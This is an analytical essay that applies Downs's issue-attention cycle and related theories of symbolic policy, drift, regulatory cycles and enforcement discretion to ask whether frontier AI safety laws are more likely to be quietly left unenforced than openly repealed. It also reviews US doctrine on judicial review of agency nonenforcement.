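# The Issue-Attention Cycle and the Quiet Nonenforcement of Technology Laws

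## What the issue-attention cycle is and what it means for a law to go unenforced

The issue-attention cycle is a model of how public interest in a social problem rises and falls. The American economist Anthony Downs proposed it in his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. Downs held that the American public seldom focuses on one domestic problem for long, however serious it is. The problem suddenly becomes prominent, holds the public's attention briefly and then fades from view, still largely unsolved.

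Legislatures often pass laws during that short time, and Downs said little about what happens to those laws afterwards. A later legislature may repeal a law, or it may leave the law in place while the agency in charge loses money and staff and stops bringing cases, so that companies have little reason to obey it. Unlike repeal, which is public, this slow loss of enforcement can go on for years before anyone outside the agency notices. Governments that have recently passed laws on advanced AI now face both possibilities.

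### Downs's model

Downs divided the cycle into five stages, which he thought vary in length but nearly always come in the same order. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public takes an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem, and they become both alarmed and confident that society can fix it quickly. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of seeing obstacles to progress as external to the structure of society, and therefore removable with enough effort and without fundamental changes to that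 structure.

The confidence fades as people realize that a real solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from people who benefit from the present arrangement. Growing car use, for instance, causes traffic jams and much of the smog, but it also gives millions of drivers a mobility they want to keep. Interest then declines, and Downs thought the start of the decline was almost imperceptible. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and push it out of their minds, some get bored, and most feel a mixture of these. By then the public is usually alarmed about another issue. The old one enters the post-problem stage, a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

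In this account, an issue loses salience, meaning its prominence in people's minds compared with other issues. People can still worry about an issue after its salience falls. Someone may still think the state of the rivers is a disgrace but name inflation when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and he wrote that those generally have three features to some degree. First, a minority (usually less than 15 percent of the population, by his estimate) suffers from the problem far more than most people do, so most people's own lives do not keep reminding them of it. Second, the social arrangements behind the suffering bring large benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. Third, the problem has no exciting qualities, or has lost them. Simonpoli, in a student guide to the model on a London School of Economics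 blog, quotes Downs's explanation that excitement matters because much of the public consumes news as a form of entertainment, so people turn from a dull problem to something more entertaining. Some issues escape the pattern. Goss and Lacombe, in *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?*, used roughly 4,500 letters to the editor from a 40-year period to show that gun control in the United States, once an episodic issue, now holds attention for years.

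The environment was Downs's main example and test case. Fortunato and Penteado (2018), in *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI*, examine this part of the essay closely. In 1972 Downs believed that Americans had reached the stage of realizing that a cleaner environment would be expensive and would conflict with their wish for a house, a second car and modern appliances. He expected the issue to reach the post-problem stage eventually, but slowly, for five reasons. Pollution is visible and frightening. It threatens a large part of the population. People can blame it on a small group of rich and powerful villains. A growing anti-pollution industry would profit from continued concern. And the goal of a better environment was so vague that almost anyone could present their own cause as part of it. Downs evidently treated his conditions as matters of degree. Pollution met them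 poorly, since it hurt far more than a small minority and was easy to dramatize, so he predicted a slower decline.

### What Downs wrote about institutions

When people use the model to predict that laws will wither, they tend to overlook what Downs wrote about the new institutions, programs and policies that governments may create while public interest is high. These "almost always persist", he wrote, and often continue to have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government founded early in its "War on Poverty". By 1972 poverty had faded as a central public issue, but the office still existed, and Downs thought many of its programs had achieved significant success. He added that they had far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would require. This is the closest he came to the idea of a hollow law, and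 he did not claim that the funding had fallen as public interest fell.

The prediction that enforcement declines as public attention fades therefore extends Downs's model and needs its own evidence. The reasoning is that a regulatory law depends on decisions repeated every year, when the legislature votes a budget, the agency fills its posts, and officials choose which cases to open. Neglecting any of these is politically risky while the public is watching. That risk falls once the public looks away, but the regulated companies still care about the law as much as before.

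Downs wrote too little about government to support this reasoning or rule it out. The political scientists Peters and Hogwood complained in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) that he left unclear whether people realize the costs of a solution before or after the government has acted. The order matters because a law may never pass if the costs become clear early. Often, though, they become clear only when officials try to carry out the law, and by then the surge of interest has produced programs and agencies that will not "automatically self-destruct". Fortunato and Penteado report a similar criticism from Newig, who in 2004 broadly endorsed the cycle but objected that it does not explain what measures governments take or how politicians react.

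Peters and Hogwood distinguished three outcomes for an organization that a government founds during such a surge. Under maintenance, it continues with the same task, either by deliberate decision or through inertia. Under termination, the government abolishes it without replacing it. Under succession, one or more new organizations with similar aims replace it. A quiet loss of enforcement would be hardest to see under maintenance, since an office can keep its name and task while doing much less.

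Some evidence supports Downs's remark about persistence. In *Political Attention to Environmental Issues*, Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries (2009) found that environmental legislation in the Netherlands became relatively more important while political talk about the environment was fading. They thought that Downs may have understated how far established institutions keep a policy going. However, they measured new legislation, and a country can go on passing environmental laws without enforcing the ones it has.

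### How a law loses its force

A law can stop having its intended effect in at least seven ways, and only in some of them does the text change.

| Way | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature removes the law | A vote and a new statute |
| Amendment | The legislature keeps the law but narrows its scope or softens its duties | A vote and a new text |
| Postponement | The legislature, or an agency with the power to do so, moves the date on which duties begin | A new date |
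| Preemption | A higher level of government overrides the law, as when Congress displaces state law | A federal statute or rule |
| Expiry | The law reaches an end date in its own text and nobody renews it | The date, for anyone who looks |
| Declared nonenforcement | Officials say openly that they will not apply a law that is in force | An order or announcement |
| Quiet nonenforcement | Officials rarely or never apply the law and announce nothing | Very little |

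Repeal, amendment, postponement and preemption make up open rollback, in which somebody with authority visibly undoes or weakens the law. Expiry is just as final but needs no decision when it happens, which can suit legislators who would rather not vote.

The law Congress passed against TikTok and other apps controlled by foreign adversaries is an example of declared nonenforcement. The Supreme Court upheld the law on a Friday, its prohibitions took effect on Sunday, January 19, 2025, and on Monday President Donald Trump told the Attorney General to suspend enforcement for 75 days (Rozenshtein, *Trump Orders 75-Day Pause on TikTok Law Enforcement*, 2025). His order, *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (White House), also barred the Justice Department from penalizing anyone for noncompliance. By September, three more orders had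 extended the pause, and the third, *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (White House, 2025), extended it until December 16. The orders did not change the statute, and anyone could read in the Federal Register that it was on hold.

Officials do not announce quiet nonenforcement in a formal document. They always have some enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide which violations to pursue, and a law can lose most of its effect through many small choices. In *Agency Underenforcement as Reviewable Abdication*, Lanza (2018) distinguishes total nonenforcement, where an agency stops enforcing a law completely, from underenforcement, and observes that agencies rarely adopt official policies on the matter. In *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, Deacon (2010) draws on examples from the George W. Bush administration and objects to the practice because it lets the executive change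 policy out of public view.

Officials can reduce enforcement of a law more quietly when it applies to few parties. According to the law review article *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, enforcement can fall a long way, though not to zero, without any public declaration, and an agency that deals with a small group can simply tell the group that the agency's priorities have shifted. It could not do that with several million undocumented immigrants or the whole marijuana trade. Laws on the most capable AI models apply to a small number of developers, so agencies could quietly reduce enforcement of those laws in the same way. A private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations, makes official neglect less damaging because plaintiffs do not have to wait for the agency to act.

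Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same while circumstances change, and it can weaken a law even if officials enforce it as diligently as before. Suppose a law covers only AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and developers then learn to get the same abilities with less. The agency could fully enforce the law and still miss the systems that worried the legislature.

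### Laws that faded and laws that nobody enforced

Suppose an agency opens 40 investigations under a privacy law in the law's second year and 3 in its tenth. Under a labeling law of the same age, it opens 3 in both years. The two laws look equally neglected if only the tenth year is considered, but enforcement has declined only for the privacy law.

The issue-attention cycle is a claim about change over time, so it might help explain the fall from 40 to 3. It does not explain the weak enforcement of the labeling law, which was just as weak when public interest was at its height. The causes there must have been present from the start. Perhaps the legislature provided no money, or defined the duties too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach. The TikTok law does not fit the cycle either, because the president suspended it a day after its prohibitions took effect, so there was no earlier level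 of enforcement to decline from.

Timing can make it hard to tell whether a law goes unenforced because the public lost interest. Legislatures often give companies a year or more before their duties begin, and an agency needs time to hire people and write rules, so public interest may be gone before the agency could bring its first case. Lost attention might then explain the lack of enforcement, but the enforcement record could not show this because there would be no earlier period of stronger enforcement to compare with. An early staffing plan that the agency later abandoned would be better evidence.

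### How to measure enforcement

An outsider judging whether a law is enforced has to rely mostly on five measures: the budget for enforcing it, the staff who work on it, the investigations they open, the penalties they impose, and the share of covered firms that comply.

Budgets and staff numbers are usually the easiest figures to find. Peters and Hogwood distrusted them as signs of political attention, partly because budgets change for reasons that involve no political interest, such as a gradual rise in the number of people entitled to a benefit. They preferred to count the founding, replacement and abolition of agencies. Those counts are less useful for studying enforcement, because an agency can survive for decades with nobody working on a particular law. Budgets and staff numbers are more useful because they show whether a team has the investigators it needs. The figures have to be for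 the law in question, though, because an agency's total budget can grow while one of its teams shrinks.

Investigations and penalties measure enforcement more directly, but both can fall for a good reason. If firms obey, there is less to punish, so ten years without a fine could mean that a law works or that everyone ignores it. The compliance rate distinguishes these cases, but it is the hardest of the five measures to get, since somebody has to check the firms one by one and know which ones the law covers. This is especially difficult with disclosure laws. When a company has published nothing, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or is outside its scope, a situation known as null compliance. The best evidence that enforcement is fading would be a fall in staff and cases over several years, together with poor or worsening compliance.

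### The AI laws

A frontier AI law puts transparency or safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

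AI fits one of Downs's conditions well, because the technology people worry about also brings large benefits to its makers and users. It is less clear that AI fits the other two, since the most serious risks these laws address would not fall on a minority alone, and new incidents may keep the subject exciting for a long time.

Opponents of the laws can seek repeal or amendment, and they can also ask Congress to preempt the three state laws. These steps require votes and happen in public. The laws could also stay in force while the offices that enforce them lose staff and open fewer cases each year, until a developer that ignores its duties faces hardly any risk. The question for AI transparency and safety laws is whether this kind of decline in enforcement is more likely than repeal.

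## Theories of why a law is left unenforced instead of repealed

A law that does little can stay on the books for decades if people get something from its mere existence. The political scientist Murray Edelman developed this idea in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960). He wrote that a group may want two things from the regulation of business. One is resources, which for Edelman included freedom to act as well as goods, and the other is symbols suggesting that somebody has brought a threat under control. The same statute can give the public the symbols while leaving the resources with the industry.

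Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), a blog post by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes at length from the book in which Edelman expanded the argument. Edelman argued that small, organized groups have precise information and pursue specific benefits, while large, unorganized groups have vague information and respond to symbols. When a statute passes, the large group goes quiet, and the organized group keeps dealing with the agency that applies it. Edelman thought that antitrust and banking laws largely served to reassure most voters, and that this reassurance let organized groups claim more than they could have without those laws. He observed that the Federal Communications Commission wrote most emphatically about public service when it was allowing ownership to become more concentrated.

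If Edelman was right, the industry has little reason to seek repeal, because repeal would only alarm people the statute has calmed. The public also has trouble noticing when a law goes unenforced. In *Smart Growth*, Cahn quotes Edelman's view that anxious people facing an ambiguous problem are eager to believe that publicized government actions work.

Kling applied Edelman's theory to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and expected Elizabeth Warren, who had proposed it, to provide reassurance while the banks kept the real benefits. A reader replied under the post that the banks were fighting Warren, which would be odd if she were only a symbol. Industry opposition may therefore be a useful test of whether a law is only symbolic, since companies seldom spend heavily to remove a law that costs them nothing. Edelman's theory also does little to explain why enforcement declines, because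 a law that exists to reassure people could go unenforced from its first day.

### Hacker's table

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the political scientist Jacob Hacker asked what opponents do about a policy they dislike but cannot easily repeal. Most scholars then believed that American social programs had survived the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s, because their rules had changed little. Hacker objected that the same rules now protected people against a smaller share of the risks they faced.

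One of Hacker's examples is the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed the plans themselves, and companies rushed to set up such plans. When states later tried to help the growing number of uninsured people, the clause hindered them. Employers only had to stop Congress from revising it, which they did fairly easily. Hacker calls the result policy drift, and he stresses that people often cause it deliberately by blocking updates to the law.

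Hacker then offered a simple model of the choice opponents face. They ask how easily they can get what they want within the existing policy and how hard it would be to replace it. How easily they can work within the policy depends on its design, especially how much discretion it gives the people who carry it out, and on how strong its supporters are. The difficulty of replacing it depends mainly on the political system, and is greater when more bodies must agree to the change and when their views are further apart. Hacker combined the two answers in a table.

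| | Hard to redirect from within (little discretion, strong supporters) | Easy to redirect from within (much discretion, weak supporters) |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal change is hard** | Drift: the policy stays the same while circumstances change. Example: social programs that cover fewer of people's risks | Conversion: the people who run the policy turn it to other ends. Example: employers restructuring subsidized workplace benefits |
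| **Formal change is easy** | Layering: legislators add a new policy and leave the old one. Example: tax breaks for private retirement accounts | Revision: legislators reform, replace or abolish the policy. Example: the 1996 welfare reform |

Quiet nonenforcement fits better under conversion than under drift, because officials use their discretion to change what the law does. Hacker mentions a similar process, "bureaucratic disentitlement," in which front-line administrators withhold benefits. An AI law could undergo both drift and conversion if its computing threshold went out of date while the attorney general's office stopped opening cases.

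The comparison with social programs is imperfect because the gains and harms from repealing a business regulation are usually distributed in the opposite way. Hacker was building on Paul Pierson, who argued that cutting a social program is politically dangerous because it hurts identifiable people a great deal and helps everyone else only slightly. Repealing a reporting duty for AI developers would help a few companies noticeably and spread the harm thinly across the public. Open repeal may therefore be easier for opponents of such a law than it was for opponents of Social Security.

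### Where one party controls the state

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all passed when Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, which lets one party change a law without the other's consent. The laws also give officials much discretion, and their beneficiaries are scattered. That puts them in the bottom right of Hacker's table, where he considers a policy highly vulnerable to formal revision. If the laws gained strong supporters, they would move to the bottom left, and legislators might add a more lenient scheme beside them. The table doesn't predict fading in either case.

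I would not rely much on that prediction alone if "easy" means only that one party has the votes. Hacker's measure of the difficulty of formal change includes what the decision-makers want. In these states, the party that could repeal the law is the party that passed it, so its legislators would have to reverse themselves in public. They might find it easier to amend the law to narrow its duties.

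Hacker also wrote that opponents who can "very easily" get their way within a policy may leave it alone even when they could change it with almost no difficulty. His table has no separate cell for this case. A developer, for example, has little to gain from a public fight over a law that nobody enforces. One-party control is therefore most likely to lead to open revision when enforcement is strong enough to hurt developers.

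### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, added a theory of timing. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, well-funded groups usually beat large, dispersed ones. Investors are numerous and badly organized, so the financial industry normally prevails. But after a crash, angry voters give ambitious politicians a reason to organize them, and Congress passes a reform. When the anger subsides, the industry regains its advantage, and the law goes through half-hearted implementation, then "tepid enforcement", then erosion by the legislature. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Because weak enforcement precedes open rollback in this cycle, a weakly enforced law could still be amended later.

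Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, applies Downs's issue-attention cycle to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Section 956 of the act told regulators to curb bonuses that encourage bankers to take dangerous risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and circulated another version in 2016, tougher in some respects and softer in others, but adopted neither. The Trump administration then shelved the project, without Congress having to repeal anything. Libgober, in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, points out that Dodd-Frank contained more than 300 instructions to write rules and could not take full effect until agencies had finished them.

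Congress openly rolled back other parts of the act. In 2018 it raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks. Coffee conceded that the original threshold was probably too low, but noted that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two figures.

Coffee's evidence on enforcement is thinner. He cites new actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against public companies, which fell to 15 in the first half of 2018, 67 percent fewer than a year earlier. Lost attention is a poor explanation for such a sudden fall nearly ten years after the crisis. Coffee says that the Obama administration obtained huge settlements from the largest banks in its final years, so the change of president fits the timing better. He also gives party control a large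 role when he compares continents. He thought both reform and retreat moved more slowly in the European Union because no single party can take it over, as one can Congress. But he allowed that Europe's retreat may not have started yet.

The cycle also has no fixed length, so almost any law's history can be made to fit it. Britain's ban on chartering companies privately, which followed the South Sea Bubble of 1720, lasted until the railway age. The American securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank stood for a few years before it was changed significantly. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, found that the strictness of American reforms after 2008 varied over time and between banking and asset management. He attributed the differences partly to regulators' beliefs about the purpose of regulation, which a theory based on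 public attention alone would leave out.

### Cutting an agency's capacity

Officials can also weaken a law without making any decision about it. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how a president can systematically undermine an agency's ability to do its job by leaving posts empty, refusing to appoint permanent leaders, moving money elsewhere, pushing experts aside, loading the staff with busywork or attacking the agency's reputation. The paper contrasts this with "substantive" deregulation, which targets particular rules and usually has to follow public procedures. It counts ordinary shifts in enforcement priorities as substantive. It argues that structural damage is harder to see, challenge and repair, since a successor must rebuild the staff before enforcing anything.

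The theory explains how many laws can weaken together, including some that the president had no view on. It does not require the public to lose interest, and the process can be highly visible even though the statutes stay the same. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) describes an administration that ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop all work, while Elon Musk posted a tombstone for it online. The president also fired members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, leaving both without the quorum they needed for most formal work.

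Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, argues that presidents need capable agencies, as well as control over them, to carry out their own policies. This gives an official some reason not to cut staff who are useful for other work. That reason would not protect a small team that handles only one unpopular AI law. A governor or state attorney general could let that team shrink by not replacing people who leave.

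### Why some laws last

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law reshapes the politics around it. Hacker uses this idea to explain why older Americans could defend Social Security while poor families could not stop the 1996 welfare reform. He expects a policy to last longer if it creates large organizations that are expensive to set up, benefits organized groups, or leads people to make major decisions assuming it will continue.

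Regulation can create defenders of this kind among companies. Once a firm has hired compliance staff and built a reporting system, repeal saves it less money, and it may want rivals to bear the same costs. Auditors and consultants depend on the law for their fees. The Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* treats this as a defect, arguing that each regulation tends to create interests that depend on it, and that reform is least likely where policy serves the public worst. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which should give auditing firms a reason to defend the law after 2028. But they could still do little for enforcement, because they earn their fees even if no official reads the reports.

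To create such a defender, Coffee proposed a permanent watchdog outside the government. Fees on the industry would fund it, and its members would choose their own successors. It would comment publicly on proposed rules and perhaps delay weak ones. Congress could still abolish it, but regulators would no longer face pressure from only one side.

Political scientist Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* examines what happens to reforms after enactment. He argues that reforms last when they break up the coalition behind the old policy and lead businesses to invest in the new one. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered rates and removed many tax breaks, but it left in place the committees and lobbies that had produced them, and Congress gradually added new breaks. Airline deregulation held up much better. The government abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and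 routes, and the airlines reorganized around competition.

By this standard, a new disclosure duty looks fragile if it doesn't change companies' products or business plans. But Congress undid the tax reform through votes, so weak feedback can lead to open rollback as well as neglect. Airline deregulation also had an advantage that no AI safety law has, because it could survive if officials did nothing, while a duty to report incidents needs somebody to enforce it every year.

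Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, accept that attention comes in bursts but draw a different conclusion from Coffee's. In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, small communities of specialists handle most issues, and policy changes slowly. Occasionally an issue reaches Congress and the president, newcomers join the debate, and policy jumps to a new level. Like Downs, they expect the institutions created then to outlast the public's interest. Their example is crime. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together in the late 1960s, and Congress passed a major crime act in 1968. The three measures then stopped moving together, yet federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

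Part of that money was grants to state and local governments, which had an incentive to ask for more. Companies, by contrast, do not lobby for more inspections of themselves. Whether a regulatory law keeps its force therefore depends a good deal on who remains in the community of specialists after the public loses interest. The law may keep its force if that community includes independent researchers and determined prosecutors, but it may not if the community is mostly the regulated firms and a small office that depends on them for information.

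Roberta Romano of Yale Law School disagrees most sharply with Coffee. Her "iron law of financial regulation" holds that Congress legislates in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong, and that the mistakes are then hard to undo because American institutions favor whatever is already in force. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, she attributes the act's costly implementation to its political origins. Coffee fears that the industry will gradually weaken a good law, but Romano is concerned about the continuing costs of a bad one. She has argued for expiry dates and compulsory reviews, so that legislators must reconsider a law when they know more.

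Coffee agrees that hurried laws contain errors, but he thinks the second half of the cycle usually removes them quickly. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, small companies complained about the cost of auditing their internal controls. The accounting regulator relaxed the requirement in 2006, and Congress exempted many growing companies in 2012. This example weakens Romano's claim that mistakes persist, but it does not show that most of them disappear. If Coffee is right about timing, an expiry date would bring a law up for review when public anger had faded and the industry was at its strongest. Opponents could then end the law by preventing a vote.

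### The firm's calculation

Whether a law that survives on paper has any force depends on what companies do. Consider a firm that cares only about money. Let *p* be the chance that it will pay a penalty if it breaks the law, *F* the size of the penalty and *C* the cost of complying. The firm complies if

*p* × *F* > *C*.

With a $1 million penalty and a hypothetical compliance cost of $300,000, a company complies only if its chance of being penalized exceeds 30 percent.

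Suppose an office with ten investigators would catch and penalize a violator half the time, and that this chance falls in proportion to the number of investigators. These numbers are also invented.

| Investigators | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | The firm's choice | Penalty at which the firm would break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | $500,000 | Comply | $600,000 |
| 8 | 40% | $400,000 | Comply | $750,000 |
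| 6 | 30% | $300,000 | Indifferent | $1 million |
| 4 | 20% | $200,000 | Ignore the law | $1.5 million |
| 2 | 10% | $100,000 | Ignore the law | $3 million |

The office can lose three investigators without changing the firm's behavior. When it loses the fifth, the chance drops to 25 percent and the firm stops complying. Compliance may therefore remain good even when an office is close to being too small. If firms had different costs, compliance would decline more gradually, beginning with the firms that find it most expensive.

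Sunk costs change the result. Suppose $200,000 of the $300,000 pays for setting up a reporting system, and only $100,000 recurs each year. Once the firm has built the system, a chance of a penalty just over 10 percent is enough to keep it complying. Three investigators could then maintain compliance that took at least seven to establish. This is a small example of policy feedback, and it makes the first years of enforcement unusually important, because the firm might never build the system if there are only three investigators at the start.

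Firms respond to the chance of enforcement they believe they face. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) models the finding that publicized enforcement successes reduce offending for a time. One prominent case could keep firms cautious after the investigators have left. The effect wears off, and a handful of AI developers with good lawyers would probably notice an inactive enforcement office sooner than thousands of small businesses would.

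The sum also leaves out losses that the agency does not impose. A developer caught hiding a safety incident could lose the trust of customers and staff, and business customers may demand a published safety framework before they sign a contract. For a company that earns billions, these losses could far exceed a $1 million penalty. But they depend on somebody finding out, which is difficult when outsiders cannot tell whether the law covers a firm that has disclosed nothing. Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection without any new investigators, but a report to an unstaffed office may go no further unless the press or a court takes it up. Where a law allows private lawsuits, they add to the risk, and Congress has relied on them far more often since the late 1960s, according to *Legislating for Litigation*. The sum also omits factors that make compliance less attractive, such as the risk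 that a published document will help competitors or supply evidence for a lawsuit.

Many firms also obey the law because it is the law, but nobody knows how many. Regulators often repeat an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20 percent of people will comply with any rule, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will comply as long as they expect the evaders to be caught. A Cato Institute essay (2024) traces the estimate to Bowles's memoir and argues that it may no longer hold after nearly 80 years and a steep fall in trust in government. *Building Better Compliance* adds that nobody routinely collects data on corporate compliance across the economy, so there is no good modern figure.

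The same arithmetic helps explain why a neglected law might escape repeal. With ten investigators, the firm complies, so repeal would save it the $300,000 cost of compliance. With two, it ignores the law, and repeal would save it only the expected penalty of $100,000. Each cut in enforcement below the 30 percent mark therefore reduces what the firm would pay a lobbyist to seek repeal. Its main reason to keep paying is the fear that a later attorney general will hire investigators again, perhaps in time to punish violations from the years of weak enforcement.

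## What legal doctrine allows officials to leave unenforced

American courts rarely order officials to enforce a law. A company fined by an agency can ask a judge to cancel the fine, but someone who thinks the agency should have fined a company usually cannot get a judge to consider the question. The federal rules on this come mainly from two Supreme Court cases, one about the drugs used in executions and one about immigration arrests.

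### The presumption against review

In the earlier case, prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas who faced death by lethal injection petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argued that the states were using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved, and that untrained staff might not bring about a quick and painless death. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the drugs, seize prison supplies and recommend prosecutions. The commissioner refused. He doubted that the agency had authority over executions, and said it generally acted against unapproved uses only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. An appeals court found the refusal irrational and ordered the FDA to carry out its duties.

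The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, lets people challenge an agency's failure to act unless the law commits the decision to the agency's discretion. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume a refusal to enforce falls within this exception. An agency has to judge whether it would win a case and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about both than a judge does. Refusing to enforce also coerces nobody, and it resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

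Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when to act. Rehnquist contrasted the drug statute with a labor law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a complaint about a union election and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. The drug statute only authorized investigations. It also provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but he would not read such a common phrase as an order to prosecute every violator. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson 2018) describes a later case with similar facts and the opposite result. In 2013 an appeals court let prisoners challenge the FDA's failure to stop imports of execution drugs, because Congress had specified when the agency must decide whether an imported drug appears to break the law.

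According to a footnote in *Heckler*, courts might also step in when an agency refuses to act solely because it thinks it has no authority, or when it has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its duties. Justice William Brennan joined the opinion on the understanding that courts could also hear cases about a pattern of nonenforcement, a refusal to apply a regulation still in effect, a violation of constitutional rights or a bribe. Brennan's reading would cover more cases of quiet nonenforcement, since an agency that opens fewer cases each year has not expressly adopted a policy.

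Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have reviewed the FDA's refusal and upheld it, since the agency had more pressing problems and the alleged violation affected only about 200 people. He worried that the presumption would protect an agency even if it used scarce resources as a pretext. He also thought the comparison with prosecutors was weak, because a prosecution punishes a past wrong on behalf of society, while regulation often protects particular people from future injury.

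The Court later gave spending decisions similar protection. In *Lincoln v. Vigil*, Justice Souter treated an agency's division of a lump-sum appropriation as another choice that courts traditionally do not review. An agency head can therefore move money away from enforcing one law without court review of either the transfer or the resulting drop in enforcement cases, unless Congress has reserved the money for that law.

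### Who may sue

In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to focus on suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. Texas and Louisiana sued, citing two statutes under which, in their reading, the department "shall" arrest certain other noncitizens. After *Heckler*, that word looked like a promising basis for a case. The states also persuaded a trial judge that the policy cost them money.

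In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the states had no standing, meaning that they lacked the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue in federal court. It did not decide what the statutes required. Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on a 1973 case in which a woman challenged a state's policy of not prosecuting certain child-support violations, and the Court held that a person has no legally recognizable interest in the prosecution of somebody else. Kavanaugh also noted that all five administrations since the statutes took their current form had lacked the resources to arrest everyone the statutes covered. Ray (2023), in *United States v. Texas, Explained*, writes that the government can deport roughly 400,000 people a year, while more than 11 million people in the country are deportable.

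The vote was 8 to 1, but only five justices accepted this reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues thought that the states had suffered a real injury but thought another statute barred the lower courts from ordering a remedy. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting alone, thought "shall" left the department no choice.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority said the answer might change if the executive wholly abandoned its duty to enforce a statute, or if Congress specifically authorized certain people to sue and judges to order enforcement. It also stressed that it had not found the policy lawful, and it pointed critics to congressional oversight, the budget and elections instead of lawsuits. Those remedies depend on legislators and voters taking an interest, so they are likely to be weakest after public attention has faded.

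### The incentive to deregulate quietly

A president who wants to repeal a regulation has to publish a proposal, answer comments and defend the result in court, but can tell officials to bring fewer cases without doing any of this. Deacon argued in 2010 that the *Heckler* presumption therefore encourages presidents to deregulate by manipulating enforcement. He suggested that courts should review rulemaking less strictly, so that presidents would find it easier to deregulate openly and voters could hold them responsible.

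The law review article *Accountability for Nonenforcement* gives examples of enforcement falling sharply without an announcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau brought 66 actions in the year to March 2017. In the six months after its director left in November 2017, it brought only one, against Wells Fargo. The Department of Housing and Urban Development froze fair housing cases while its spokesman denied any change of mission. The number of Wall Street firms paying the Securities and Exchange Commission penalties of at least $1 million rose from 21 in 2013 to 42 in 2016. After a new chairman took office in 2017, the commission brought only one new case of that size through the end of September.

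Courts could not easily have reviewed these declines, because without a document ordering officials to stop enforcing the law, a plaintiff would struggle to distinguish abdication from a change of priorities. The article concedes that the securities figures do not prove that the commission had adopted a secret policy. All three declines also closely followed a change of administration, so they are better evidence that enforcement can fall without an announcement than that a loss of public attention causes it to fall.

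The article also argues that the doctrine favors well-connected companies, because an agency can quietly tell a small group that its priorities have shifted. President Obama, by contrast, had to announce his immigration programs, and the announcement of one, DAPA, gave Texas something to challenge. The 2023 ruling weakens this argument a little, because the Court turned away a challenge to published priorities. Ray explains that Kavanaugh distinguished DAPA because it also gave people benefits, namely permission to work. An agency that announces narrower priorities without granting benefits now has less to fear from a lawsuit, though it may still prefer to avoid the publicity.

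Even a successful plaintiff might gain little, because an agency ordered to enforce a law could reply that it had no money or had found no violations. The article therefore favors political remedies, and suggests that agencies publish their raw enforcement data so that outsiders can see when enforcement declines.

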